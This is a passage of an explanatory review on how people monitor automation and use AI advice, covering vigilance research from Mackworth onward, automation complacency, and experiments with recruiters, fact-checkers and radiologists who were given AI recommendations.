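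Chen and colleagues call this concentrated shutdown. They also find a milder problem, attention dilution, when people sort cases into four categories with unequal stakes. Advice that makes a routine category look likely draws effort away from telling the important ones apart. In their example the loss is only about 0.6%. For sorting tasks like this, under the entropy cost, advice never does harm if all the categories matter equally or if there are three or fewer.

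Chen and colleagues prove that whenever harmful advice exists, there is a series of increasingly informative AIs along which decision quality first falls and then rises, much like Dell'Acqua's U. Making the advice easier to understand does not always help either. In one of their examples, decision quality is 3.71 with no AI and 3.47 when the person can interpret the AI's advice without effort. It returns to 3.71 when the advice is so hard to interpret that the person ignores it.

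### Accuracy and net benefit

In the treatment example, the doctor is better off with the AI, but patients are worse off on average. In the table of recruiters, the payoff after effort rises at every step, from 0.90 to 0.98, even where joint accuracy falls. Joint accuracy measures only the decision, while net benefit also counts the effort that went into it.

Net benefit rises for much the same reason that a user's total cost falls as autonomy rises. Someone who receives better information for free can ignore it, so they will change course only if they expect to gain. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) formalizes this for someone who acts on an AI's prediction without checking it. Each action's expected payoff is a straight line when plotted against the probability of the predicted event. The person picks the action whose line is highest at that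 probability, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines is convex. More informative predictions spread the person's beliefs out, which raises the average payoff on a convex curve.

The argument assumes that, after receiving advice, the person can still investigate as before with no more effort. This holds when a check takes a fixed effort of 0.1 with or without the AI. It also holds when effort is measured by entropy, because repeating an old investigation after good advice then never takes more effort on average. But Chen and colleagues give an example in which effort is based on the squares of the probabilities, and advice lowers decision quality by 22% and net benefit by 21%. In that example, the tests that the person would have run without the AI take 0.48 in effort before the advice and, on average, 0.66 after it. Nobody knows how often human thinking works like this, though people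 who struggle to put a suggested answer out of their minds may recognise the problem.

Using the advice can also take effort. Gans considers a person who has to process a detailed probability and compare it with the right threshold before acting. If this takes enough effort, a cruder AI whose recommendations already reflect the person's priorities can serve them better than a more informative one.

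The second assumption is that the person who saves the effort also bears the consequences of the decision. If a recruiter saves time by accepting advice that is 95% reliable, the employer is left with the bad hires. Choices that are sensible for each user may still leave other people worse off. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) examines a model in which more accurate AI helps each person decide but erodes society's shared general knowledge. In the model, the lost knowledge can outweigh the better advice past a certain level of accuracy. Whether this happens depends on how much people cut their effort as AI improves, and on how much general knowledge and personalised advice complement each other.

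The person must also know how good the AI is. Suppose the recruiter believes the AI has a precision of 5 when it is really 2. The recruiter then checks only 27% of candidates, when checking 80% would be best, and gets 13% of all candidates wrong. The payoff after effort is 0.84, compared with 0.90 from acting alone. So trusting the AI too much can make its advice worse than none, even when getting the advice takes no effort. Too much distrust can't have this effect if checks are perfect, because a recruiter who distrusts the AI completely is acting alone.

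## Vigilance: how well people keep watch over a system that rarely fails

Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, define vigilance as the ability to monitor the environment and detect rare but critical events. Supervising a machine that seldom fails requires a good deal of it. Lapses in vigilance differ from decisions to save effort, such as a recruiter's choice to accept an AI's advice unread. A lifeguard who misses a struggling swimmer late in a long shift usually hasn't chosen to pay less attention.

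### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the British military asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. Mackworth recreated the operators' working conditions in a laboratory, where participants watched a six-inch pointer move around a plain white surface, one step a second, and reported whenever it skipped a step. It skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, about once in every hundred movements.

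*Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) summarises the results Mackworth published in 1948. Participants missed far more of the clock's skips after the first 30 minutes, and their performance stayed low for the rest of a two-hour watch, a pattern called the vigilance decrement. Participants who took a half-hour break after the first 30 minutes recovered completely.

Mackworth also gave some groups something else to attend to during the two hours. One group had to listen for a telephone, which made them worse overall. When the call came after an hour, with a message encouraging them to try harder, they improved sharply. Another group followed a second display on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth had warned them to be on high alert at that point and to expect more skips, but their performance did not change.

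Shalev concludes that people cannot keep up their performance over long periods. The telephone result fits poorly with this, because participants whose performance had slumped improved as soon as somebody urged them on. But the full recovery after a break suggests that some capacity had been depleted and needed rest. Psychologists still disagree about which result is the better guide.

### Why watching gets harder

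People may start to miss signals because their sensitivity falls, so that signals and harmless events look more alike to them, or because they become more cautious and report a signal only when they are surer of it. Hemmerich and colleagues note that recent studies link the vigilance decrement to growing caution and momentary lapses more consistently than to lost sensitivity.

The leading explanation for why people get worse at watching over time has long been that it is hard work and uses up a limited mental resource, which only rest restores. Performance falls faster when signals are harder to tell apart and when people are short of sleep, which supports this explanation. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* (2026) describes further support from experiments in which accuracy fell more over time if the task made demands on spatial working memory.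 Other experiments have found no effect of working memory.

The rival explanation is that watching is too easy, so people get bored, start to respond automatically, and let their minds wander. Participants in long experiments report more unrelated thoughts as time passes, and they often do better when researchers make the task more varied or engaging. In one experiment, performance declined over time under light and heavy mental loads but not under a moderate one, though researchers have not always been able to repeat that result.

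Some psychologists combine the two ideas in the resource-control account. It holds that people have as much mental capacity at the end of a watch as at the start, but their control over where it goes, called executive control, gradually weakens, and more of it drifts to their own thoughts. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* (2022) found that executive control does weaken alongside vigilance. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, however, the correlation between the two declines is fairly small, and another study found no weakening of executive control.

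In the opportunity-cost account, people keep weighing the task against more rewarding things they could be doing, and their effort shifts accordingly. This resembles the economists' idea of chosen attention, except that the weighing is largely unconscious, so people may not notice its effects or be able to override them.

Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, looked for a prediction on which these accounts differ. Telling people how well they are doing might make them try harder throughout. But if watching drains a resource, their performance should still fall at the same rate, because feedback doesn't restore the resource. If people are instead drifting towards other thoughts, regular feedback could bring their attention back to the task and slow the decline.

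In the first experiment, 595 students watched characters flash on a screen, about one a second for nine minutes. They pressed a key for a zero, which was one character in six, and ignored the letter D and its mirror image. The task paused for ten seconds after every 90 characters, and about half of the students then saw their accuracy for the stretch they had just finished. Between the first and last stretches, sensitivity fell by 0.60 standard deviations among students who saw no scores and hardly changed among those who did. Part of that difference came from a jump in sensitivity after the first score. From the second stretch onwards, sensitivity fell in both groups, by 0.50 standard deviations without scores and 0.27 with them.

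A second experiment, with 99 students, lasted twice as long and gave a similar result. The fall was 1.09 standard deviations without scores and 0.40 with them. Robison and colleagues say the feedback eliminated the decrement in both experiments, but the fall of 0.40 was statistically significant in their own test.

In the third experiment, with 281 students at a different university, the scores made no difference. These students did better at the task overall. Robison and colleagues suspected that the samples differed in reasoning ability, and concluded that feedback and cognitive ability interact to reduce the decline.

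Two of the three experiments are therefore evidence against a mental resource that drains at a fixed rate, but they don't rule out a reserve that people draw on only when a task seems worth it. Hemmerich and colleagues describe one theory of such a reserve, in which brain cells store glycogen, a form of glucose, for short bursts of demanding work. A reserve like this would also explain why Mackworth's telephone call worked. *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* (2016) reported that the prospect of money can reduce the decline, but Hemmerich and colleagues describe the benefit of rewards as brief.

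Researchers disagree about whether the decrement occurs outside the laboratory. The psychologist Peter Hancock argues that experimenters create it by making people keep a pointless watch they would never have chosen. A study of mammogram reading offers some support for this view, since radiologists' ability to spot signs of cancer did not decline with time. But radiologists reading mammograms have an image to interpret every few moments, so they are much busier than someone waiting for a machine to fail. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that surveillance staff, military observers and drivers of automated cars do get worse with time.

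### When there is hardly anything to find

People can also miss rare events without being tired or bored. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

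A screener can miss a larger share of weapons when weapons are rarer, without any loss of ability. Suppose every picture gives the screener some impression of how suspicious it is, and pictures with a weapon score on average two standard deviations higher than those without. The screener reports every picture above a threshold, set to make as few mistakes as possible. If half the pictures contain a weapon, the best threshold is halfway between the two averages, and the screener misses 16% of weapons. If one picture in ten contains a weapon, the best threshold is higher and the screener misses 54%. At one in a hundred, the screener misses 90%.

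The screener sees equally well in all three cases. But when weapons are very rare, almost any alarm will be false, so staying silent avoids more mistakes than it causes. A miss is usually much worse than a false alarm, though. A screener who considered one missed weapon as bad as 99 false alarms would use the halfway threshold even if weapons appeared only one time in a hundred.

A good AI leaves its reviewer few errors to catch. If one document in ten contains an error and the AI corrects nine out of ten errors, only one document in a hundred will still have an error when it reaches the reviewer.

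### Monitoring automation that usually works

In the early 1990s the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and colleagues tested how well people supervise an automatic monitoring system. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people used a simple flight simulator on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They kept a target centred with a joystick, managed the fuel, and were responsible for gauges that an automatic system monitored for them. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report on 24 people with much the same set-up, describes the procedure in detail.

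Sixteen faults occurred in each ten-minute block. Usually the automation detected the fault, turned on a red light and fixed the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to see that a pointer had shifted and press a key. The automation detected 14 of the 16 faults in every block for some participants and nine for others. For the rest, it alternated between the two rates from one block to the next.

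Participants caught far more of the automation's mistakes when its reliability kept changing than when it stayed constant. In the 1992 report, those with changing reliability caught more than 80% after the fourth block, while detection stayed low in the constant group. In the 1993 paper, the gap was substantial after about 20 minutes. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that consistent automation induces complacency, which means monitoring a system less than its reliability warrants. They reasoned that people form a fixed view of a machine that always behaves the same way and stop questioning it.

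Participants in Parasuraman's 1993 study who had only the gauges to watch caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability varied. Participants got worse only when other work competed for their attention, whereas Mackworth's got worse even with only one thing to look at.

Surprisingly, it made no significant difference in the 1992 study whether the constant-reliability automation missed two faults per block or seven. The finding is weak because the study split only 24 people across four arrangements, and those with the more reliable system had only two failures per block to catch. Still, it suggests that a fairly unreliable system can make people as inattentive as a better one does, provided its reliability stays constant.

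### How much monitoring is enough

The experimenters told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel because the gauges would be automated, but also to catch any fault the automation missed. A participant who glanced at the gauges only occasionally could reasonably claim to be following these instructions.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise machines, objected more generally in 2000 that a low detection rate doesn't prove complacency. Someone with several things to watch can't look at them all at once, so they will miss some signals even if they divide their glances in the best possible way. To prove complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the person should have looked and show that they looked less often. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their warning that the word serves to "blame the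 operator for failure to detect signals" when the design of the system may be at fault.

A hypothetical operator's gauges show each fault for ten seconds. Glancing at them every ten seconds catches every fault, while glancing every 30 seconds catches a third of them on average. Over ten minutes, checking every ten seconds takes 40 more glances. If the automation leaves two faults for the operator to catch in that time, each extra fault caught takes 30 glances away from other work. If it leaves seven, each takes about nine. An operator who misses two-thirds of the faults may be negligent or may have set sensible priorities, depending on how much harm a fault does and how much the other tasks matter.

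*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied this idea by calculating the best pattern of glances for a simulated flight like Parasuraman's. The best pattern was the same however reliable the automation was. In the example above, if catching a fault is worth more than 30 glances, the operator should look every ten seconds with either machine. When the researchers applied their model to existing data, people using constant, highly reliable automation had the less efficient pattern of monitoring. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, which the researchers considered inconsistent with complacency, since complacency should grow.

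In Parasuraman's study, participants with variable automation received the same instructions as the others and caught far more faults, yet they did no worse with the joystick or the fuel. So the others could apparently have watched the gauges more closely without neglecting anything the researchers measured. This comparison shows room for improvement without requiring anyone to calculate the ideal schedule for checking the gauges. It doesn't show that the others were careless, and doing better may have taken more effort.

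*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, found that both experts and beginners show complacency and that simple practice doesn't eliminate it. The review treats complacency as closely related to automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than its accuracy warrants, because both depend on where people direct their attention.

### The hardest part of the job

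In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation often leaves people with the hardest part of the job, because designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator must also check that the automatic system is working and take over when it isn't. Bainbridge doubted that people could do this checking well, citing Mackworth's finding that even motivated people can't keep close watch for more than about half an hour when little happens. Alarms only partly solve this problem, since somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working.

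Taking over is also difficult because manual skills fade without use, and an operator who steps in suddenly has had no time to build a picture of what the system has been doing. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

Later research supports the point about the missing picture. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with help from an expert system, an early form of AI that follows programmed rules. Those with a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to make decisions after the system failed. Endsley and Kiris thought the main cause was the change from actively working on the problem to passively following the system's solution. Mind-wandering may also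 contribute, but French researchers quoted by Aerossurance say nobody has yet demonstrated the causal link.

People do not always struggle to take back control. In another experiment in the 1992 report, 24 young adults worked manually for ten minutes, then with one of three tasks automated for ten minutes, then manually for another ten, and repeated the sequence four times. They did no worse after the automated periods than before them. But ten minutes is hardly long enough to forget a skill, and Parasuraman and colleagues cautioned that longer periods of automation might have different effects. In the experiment with the gauges, the automation failed completely after 100 minutes. Participants who had used constant automation then improved, but they did not catch up with the others in the remaining 20 minutes.

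Some designers have suggested handing control back to the person at intervals. According to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, researchers understand this remedy well in practice but have lacked a strong theory to explain it.

### A formula for attention that nobody chooses

When Obidzinski and Oytana modelled users who do not choose how attentive to be, they cited Bainbridge on the difficulty of holding visual attention and used the formula behind Gabaix's scale of attention:

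action = m × (right action) + (1 − m) × (default action)

The default is the action that is right on average. Suppose a driver usually needs to steer straight ahead but now has to turn the wheel by 10 degrees. With attention *m* = 0.9, the driver turns it 9 degrees, and with *m* = 0.4, only 4 degrees. The errors are 1 degree and 6 degrees, and if harm grows with the square of the error, the second does 36 times as much harm. On a straight road, both drivers steer correctly, so nobody would notice the difference between them.

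Obidzinski and Oytana suggest squared error as one possible measure of harm. Averaged over all situations, it equals ½h(1 − m)², as in the earlier example of chosen attention, but *h* now measures how widely the right action varies. In this version of their model, though, they assume that *m* starts above zero for a person working alone and falls as autonomy rises.

For example, suppose attention falls linearly as autonomy rises, so that m = 0.9 − 0.5π. At 50% autonomy, expected harm is then six times its level when the person works alone. At 90% it is three times that level, and it drops below that level only at about 97%. Harm followed a similar path when users chose their attention, but they gained more in saved effort than they lost in added harm. In this example, inattention itself saves no effort, so the only benefit to offset the added harm is that the person has to step in less often.

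The experiments partly support this assumption. People miss more when there is less to find, which fits the idea that attention falls as autonomy rises. But Parasuraman's participants were no less watchful with automation that handled 14 faults in 16 than with automation that handled nine in 16, so attention may not fall smoothly. Attention also depends on how long people have been watching and what else they have to do, which the formula leaves out. And since feedback and encouragement sometimes restore performance, people have more control over most real lapses than the formula implies.

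The model also assumes that the situations an AI hands over are no more unusual than the ones it handles, but Bainbridge's argument suggests that they are. If a car can manage ordinary roads but cannot manage strange ones, the right action will tend to be furthest from the default when the driver has to take over. Each intervention by an inattentive driver would then do more harm than the model predicts.

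## Experiments with AI advice: recruiters, fact-checkers and doctors

Good advice gives people a reason to look less closely at a case. To test whether they do, several research teams recorded how long people spent on each case, what they opened on the screen and where they looked, with and without AI advice.

### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

To test the model in which checking takes effort, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters on a freelancing platform and gave each 44 job applications to screen. They earned their normal hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. They had to decide whether to interview each candidate based only on the candidate's likely ability at mathematics. Dell'Acqua had built the applications from an OECD survey that tested adults' numeracy, so every decision had a right answer.

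One group of recruiters had no AI, and the other three had algorithms that were right 75%, 85% or 100% of the time. Recruiters with an AI read in the instructions how accurate it was. Each recruiter assessed four candidates alone and then eight with the AI, if they had one, learning after each decision whether it was correct. Dell'Acqua analysed each recruiter's remaining 32 decisions, which came with no feedback, and left out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

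| Advice | Followed the advice | Correct decisions | Confidence-weighted score | Seconds per application | Clicks per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 | 8.1 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 | 8.7 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 | 8.2 |
| Always right | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 | 8.1 |

(For the groups with an AI, the last four columns add Dell'Acqua's estimate of the AI's effect to the average for the group without one.)

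The confidence-weighted score combines whether each decision was right with how sure the recruiter was of it. A right decision scores 10 if the recruiter was extremely confident and 6 if they were hesitant. A wrong decision scores 5 if they were hesitant and 1 if they were extremely confident.

Dell'Acqua's main finding is that recruiters did better with the 75% AI than with the 85% AI. The gap in correct decisions is one percentage point, and if the two AIs had the same effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about half the time (p = 0.52). The gap in the confidence-weighted score is clearer (p = 0.06, or 0.05 after adjusting for the recruiters' experience and initial accuracy). Dell'Acqua registered both measures before the experiment, but the claim that a better AI led to worse decisions depends on the confidence-weighted score, where the gap only just reaches the usual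 0.05 threshold after the adjustment.

The difference in time is much larger. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, whom Dell'Acqua describes as falling asleep at the wheel. But the 85% AI group spent only 1.4 seconds less on each application than recruiters with no AI, a difference that could easily be chance, and clicked about as often. By contrast, recruiters with the 75% AI took one and a half times as long as those working alone.

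Dell'Acqua's model can't explain that increase, because in the model recruiters work hardest when they have no advice and check everybody. Perhaps people who half trust the advice also spend time working out why the AI disagrees with them. The recruiters with the 75% AI did not open significantly more of each CV, so they probably spent the extra ten seconds rereading or thinking. The recorded time would also include any time they spent on something else.

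Dell'Acqua concludes that most of these effects came from experienced recruiters. The 72% of recruiters who said they had considerable experience gained 3.1 percentage points of accuracy from the 75%-accurate AI, while the others gained 0.4. The experienced recruiters gained less than the others from the perfect AI, apparently because they were more willing to overrule it. These estimates are too imprecise to show that the two groups really differed.

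### Would the AI have done better alone?

In the blog post *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) points out that recruiters with the 85%-accurate AI made the right decision only about 74% of the time, which matches the published estimates (72.3% plus a gain of 2.1 points). An employer who accepted every AI recommendation, without recruiters, would have been right about 85% of the time. Collins concludes that people should not do simple prediction tasks like this one at all.

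The same figures show roughly how the recruiters' own judgement affected accuracy. Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI overruled it on about 26 of every 100 candidates. To end up at 74.4%, they must have corrected about eight of its mistakes and replaced about 18 of its right answers with wrong ones. Recruiters with the perfect AI overruled it on 15 of every 100 candidates and were wrong every time, although the instructions had told them that it was almost never wrong.

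The published figure for how often recruiters followed the 75%-accurate AI may be too low. It implies that they overruled the AI on 47 candidates in 100, so to reach 75.4% accuracy they would have had to catch about 24 of its 25 mistakes. People who are right 72% of the time unaided are unlikely to manage that.

Recruiters working alone were wrong more than a quarter of the time, so closer attention could not have corrected many of the AI's bad recommendations. In Dell'Acqua's theory, by contrast, human checks are perfect. The comparison with the AI alone also somewhat favours the AI, because engineers had trained the algorithms on the same survey that supplied the applications, and the recruiters were told to ignore everything except mathematics. Real employers keep people involved partly because applicants learn to write CVs that score well with an algorithm, and partly because a recruiter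 may have information that the software lacks.

Collins also doubts that the experiment isolated the effect of the AI's accuracy. The instructions described the 85% AI as performing "very well" with "a few mistakes" and the 75% AI as performing "well" with "some mistakes", so recruiters may have responded to the wording instead of the percentages. Practice would not have taught them much about the difference either, because in eight trial applications the better AI would typically have made one mistake and the worse one two. Collins expects the difference in recruiters' accuracy to disappear if somebody repeats the experiment, but thinks the difference in the time they spent is more likely to reappear.

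In the experiment, recruiters with high-quality AI made slightly better decisions than recruiters with no AI, though the gain was not statistically significant. Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which Collins quotes, wrongly describes their decisions as worse.

### Fact-checkers who could see how sure the AI was

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky's *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026) studied a task in which the AI's confidence varies from case to case. In July 2024, the researchers asked 1,501 American adults to judge 30 statements each, of a kind that might appear in a Wikipedia article. About 65% of the statements were true. Participants saw a link to a Google search beside each statement, along with a probability that it was true, which the researchers had derived from OpenAI's GPT-4o. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer and a chance of winning $20.

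The researchers had calibrated the probabilities, so about 80% of the statements rated at 80% were true. For each rating *x*, they measured how often participants answered correctly, which they call V(x). For comparison, a person who simply followed the AI, answering "true" when *x* is above one half and "false" when it is below, would be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger.

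| AI's rating that the statement is true | Participants' accuracy, V(x) | Accuracy from following the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 73% | 76% |
| 50% | 62% | 50% |
| 57% | 64% | 57% |
| 81% | 79% | 81% |

Participants did better than the AI when it was unsure, and worse when its rating was below 33% or above 69%. These differences almost cancelled out, so participants were right on 73.5% of statements overall, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone.

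The shape of V(x) shows whether hiding the AI's confidence could help. If a confident rating reduced people's effort so much that their accuracy dropped, a vaguer rating might be better. When the AI rates two statements at 24% and 81%, people who see those ratings are right 73% and 79% of the time, an average of 76%. If they saw only the average rating for both, about 53%, they would be right about 63% of the time. The estimated curve is approximately convex, so it passes Chen and colleagues' test for advice that does no harm. A statistical test found no evidence against convexity.

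Dell'Acqua's theoretical recruiter fails the same test because that recruiter's checks are perfect. The fact-checkers' checks were far less reliable. Without an AI rating, people in the second stage of the study judged 68.9% of statements correctly, and calling every statement true would have scored about 65%.

### Less effort, and too much faith in one's own research

Fact-checkers spent about 40% less time on a statement that the AI rated as certainly true than on one it rated as equally likely to be true or false. In the second stage, about 2,000 new participants judged some statements with a rating and some without. Seeing the ratings cut their average time from 48.3 to 44.6 seconds. It also cut the share of statements for which they clicked on the Google link from 42% to 37%, and the share for which they reported using any outside source from 69% to 63%.

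Agarwal and colleagues contrast this with a reduction of nearly 40% in Dell'Acqua's experiment. That figure compares the time spent by recruiters with the 85% AI and those with the 75% AI. Relative to working alone, the baseline in the fact-checking study, recruiters with the better AI spent about 7% less time, a difference that could be due to chance.

The researchers estimate that the lost effort reduced the accuracy of participants' own research by about 0.1 percentage points overall, too little to distinguish from zero. The loss was larger, about 2.7 points, when the AI rated a statement as probably false. Hiding the ratings to make people work harder would have lowered accuracy by much more than the extra effort would have raised it.

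When the AI gave a confident rating, participants were less accurate than the AI, mainly because they trusted their own judgement too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Giving the AI too little weight could also have lowered their accuracy, and the raw results don't distinguish the two problems. To separate them, Agarwal and colleagues used the answers people gave without an AI rating to estimate how informative people's own research was. They then compared how much people changed their judgements in response to their research and to the AI with how much a perfect reasoner would have. Correcting people's overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, and correcting their neglect of the AI would have raised it by 0.1.

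The researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis, and it assumes that everyone combines evidence in the same way. Still, it suggests that checking more may not always help, because people who put too much faith in a hurried search may do better to accept a confident rating without searching.

### Predicting how people will work with an AI

Agarwal and colleagues used the first-stage curve to predict people's accuracy under five arrangements, then tested all five on the new participants. Each person judged eight statements under each arrangement. In two of the arrangements, the AI decided the statements for which its confidence was highest, and people judged the rest.

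| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides clear cases, people see its rating on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides clear cases, people judge the rest without its ratings | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see its ratings | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three rough ratings | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without its ratings | 67.3% | 68.9% |

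Every prediction came within 1.6 percentage points of the result, which is impressive for arrangements nobody had tried. The errors matter more for some comparisons than for others, though. The researchers predicted that showing the ratings would raise accuracy by 6.2 points when people decided everything, but the actual gain was 3.5 points. A joint test of all the predictions against the results gives a p-value of 0.01, so chance is unlikely to explain all of the misses. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that statements that are easy for the AI are also easier for people, which the method ignores.

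The most accurate arrangement, in which the AI decided the clear cases, also took the least human time among those in which people saw the exact ratings. People spent an average of 20 seconds per statement, counting zero for those they never saw, compared with about 45 seconds when they decided everything. The results improved because people could no longer overrule the AI where it was most reliable.

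In the 2026 version, the researchers replaced GPT-4o's ratings with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model from mid-2026, and kept the original curve for human accuracy. With web access, Sol was right on 86.4% of 5,000 sampled statements. The best arrangement would still give people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. If people saw Sol's ratings and made every decision themselves, their predicted accuracy would be 83.0%, lower than Sol's.

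The projection assumes that people would respond to a 90% rating from Sol as they did to one from GPT-4o. People who know that the newer model is better might defer to it more, although a calibrated rating is supposed to capture that already. The researchers also examined 20 statements that Sol had apparently got wrong and found that the database's official answer was incorrect or ambiguous for 12 of them. If that small sample is typical, Sol's true error rate is well below 14%, and the share of statements on which a person could improve is probably smaller too.

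### Radiologists who took longer with AI

Doctors are a harder test because they have years of training and a professional duty to look at the whole image. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients. Depending on the round, they saw the X-ray alone or with the patient's clinical history, predictions from an AI called CheXpert, or both. The researchers measured accuracy against the average opinion of five specialists because many chest conditions have no definitive test.

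The AI system CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average. It also made them about 4% slower, or roughly seven seconds on an average reading of 167 seconds.

As with the fact-checkers, the average combines gains and losses. The predictions helped when CheXpert predicted with confidence that an abnormality was absent, and did harm when its predictions were uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this partly to the radiologists treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading. The same shadow on an X-ray can raise both the doctor's and the AI's estimate that something is wrong, so a doctor who treats the AI's estimate as separate evidence counts the shadow twice.

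The radiologists also gave the AI too little weight. In the fact-checking paper, the researchers compare the two groups on a scale where an ideal reasoner would give each source a weight of 1. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction 0.26 and their own reading 0.87, while fact-checkers gave the AI 0.8 and their own research 1.6. The researchers hypothesize that professionals know roughly how good they are but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to advice.

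### Where radiologists look

Readings that take the same time can involve different kinds of attention. In the 2025 study *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 12 breast-screening radiologists as they read 150 mammograms with and without AI. The average reading took 29.4 seconds without AI and 30.8 seconds with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

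With the AI, the radiologists looked directly at 9.5% of the breast's area instead of 11.1%, and spent 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4 on the region containing a lesion. Their accuracy also improved. The chance that they would rate a random mammogram with cancer as more suspicious than a random one without it rose from 93% to 97%. The researchers call this a more efficient search, which is accurate for these images.

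However, half of the mammograms in the study showed cancer, compared with only a small fraction in ordinary screening. A radiologist who looks less at the unmarked parts of the breast is also less likely to find a cancer that the AI has missed. In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Gommers said that the AI therefore needs to be highly accurate and that radiologists must feel accountable for their own decisions.

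Some researchers have supplied wrong advice on purpose. Taib, Partridge and colleagues, in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British national screening programme as they assessed mammograms with some incorrect AI suggestions. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, which appears to describe the same study, reports that when the AI wrongly suggested there was nothing to find, the median share of cancers readers caught fell by 32 percentage points and their eyes settled on the images less often. Ten readers make a small sample, but the two results are consistent with each other.

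Radiologists reading chest X-rays have responded to AI marks by looking at more of the image. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) showed three radiologists 180 X-rays with boxes around possible nodules, and the same X-rays without boxes at least two weeks later. When a box correctly marked a nodule, the radiologists found the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner but spent 4.9 seconds longer on the whole image, and their gaze covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs.

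The study has obvious weaknesses. All three radiologists saw the boxes first, so some of the apparent slowing may be due to their reading faster the second time. The boxes were simulated, and the eye-tracking results cover only the correct ones.

The three radiologists responded differently. One agreed with the boxes, or with their absence, on 95% of the images and was also the fastest, typically taking about five seconds on an image with a correct box. On 12 X-rays, the researchers had left a real nodule unmarked and drawn no other boxes. The fastest radiologist was right on two of these, compared with eight in the session without boxes. The other two each did slightly better on these images in the session with boxes. An average across the three would have hidden the fastest radiologist's sharp drop in attention to unmarked nodules.

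Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, a paper on liability for AI, cites a crossover study by Wang and colleagues (2023) in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Bauer attributes 45.5% of the errors they made with AI to automation bias. Because this is a share of the errors that remained, it doesn't show how closely the clinicians looked, or whether they made more or fewer errors than they would have made alone.

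### When help lowered effort and when it raised it

Total effort fell most clearly among the fact-checkers. They could finish with a statement by moving a slider, so a rating close to 0% or 100% made it easy to stop early. Radiologists had to assess the whole image whatever the software marked, and their total time barely changed with the mammograms or with CheXpert. In the small study with boxes around nodules, their time rose by 4.9 seconds, a large increase for readings that typically took four to ten seconds without boxes. The AI also changed where radiologists looked in the studies that tracked their eyes.

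Effort rose when the advice created extra work, as it may have done for the recruiters with the 75% AI and for the radiologists who inspected a marked nodule and then kept searching. One explanation is Boyacı and colleagues' model, in which advice can leave a person less sure, but it doesn't fit the fact-checkers' behavior well. They already knew that about 65% of the statements were true, so a rating near 50% should have left them less certain and made them work harder. But for ratings between 25% and 75%, they spent about a second less than people who saw no rating, which is no clear change, and were slightly less likely to consult an outside source.

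More effort did not reliably lead to better decisions. Radiologists reading chest X-rays with CheXpert worked a little longer but did no better on average, while fact-checkers who saw AI ratings worked less and were more accurate. Recruiters whose AI was 75% accurate spent 50% longer on each application than those working alone and were three percentage points more accurate. They could have nearly matched that gain by copying the AI.

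Their extra care may not have lasted, either. They spent 12.5 seconds longer per application than recruiters without an AI on the first 16 applications that counted, but only 7.8 seconds longer on the last 16. The drop may be due to chance, but those 32 applications took them only about a quarter of an hour, and a recruiter who used the same tool every day would have much longer to get used to it.

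## Drivers using partial automation

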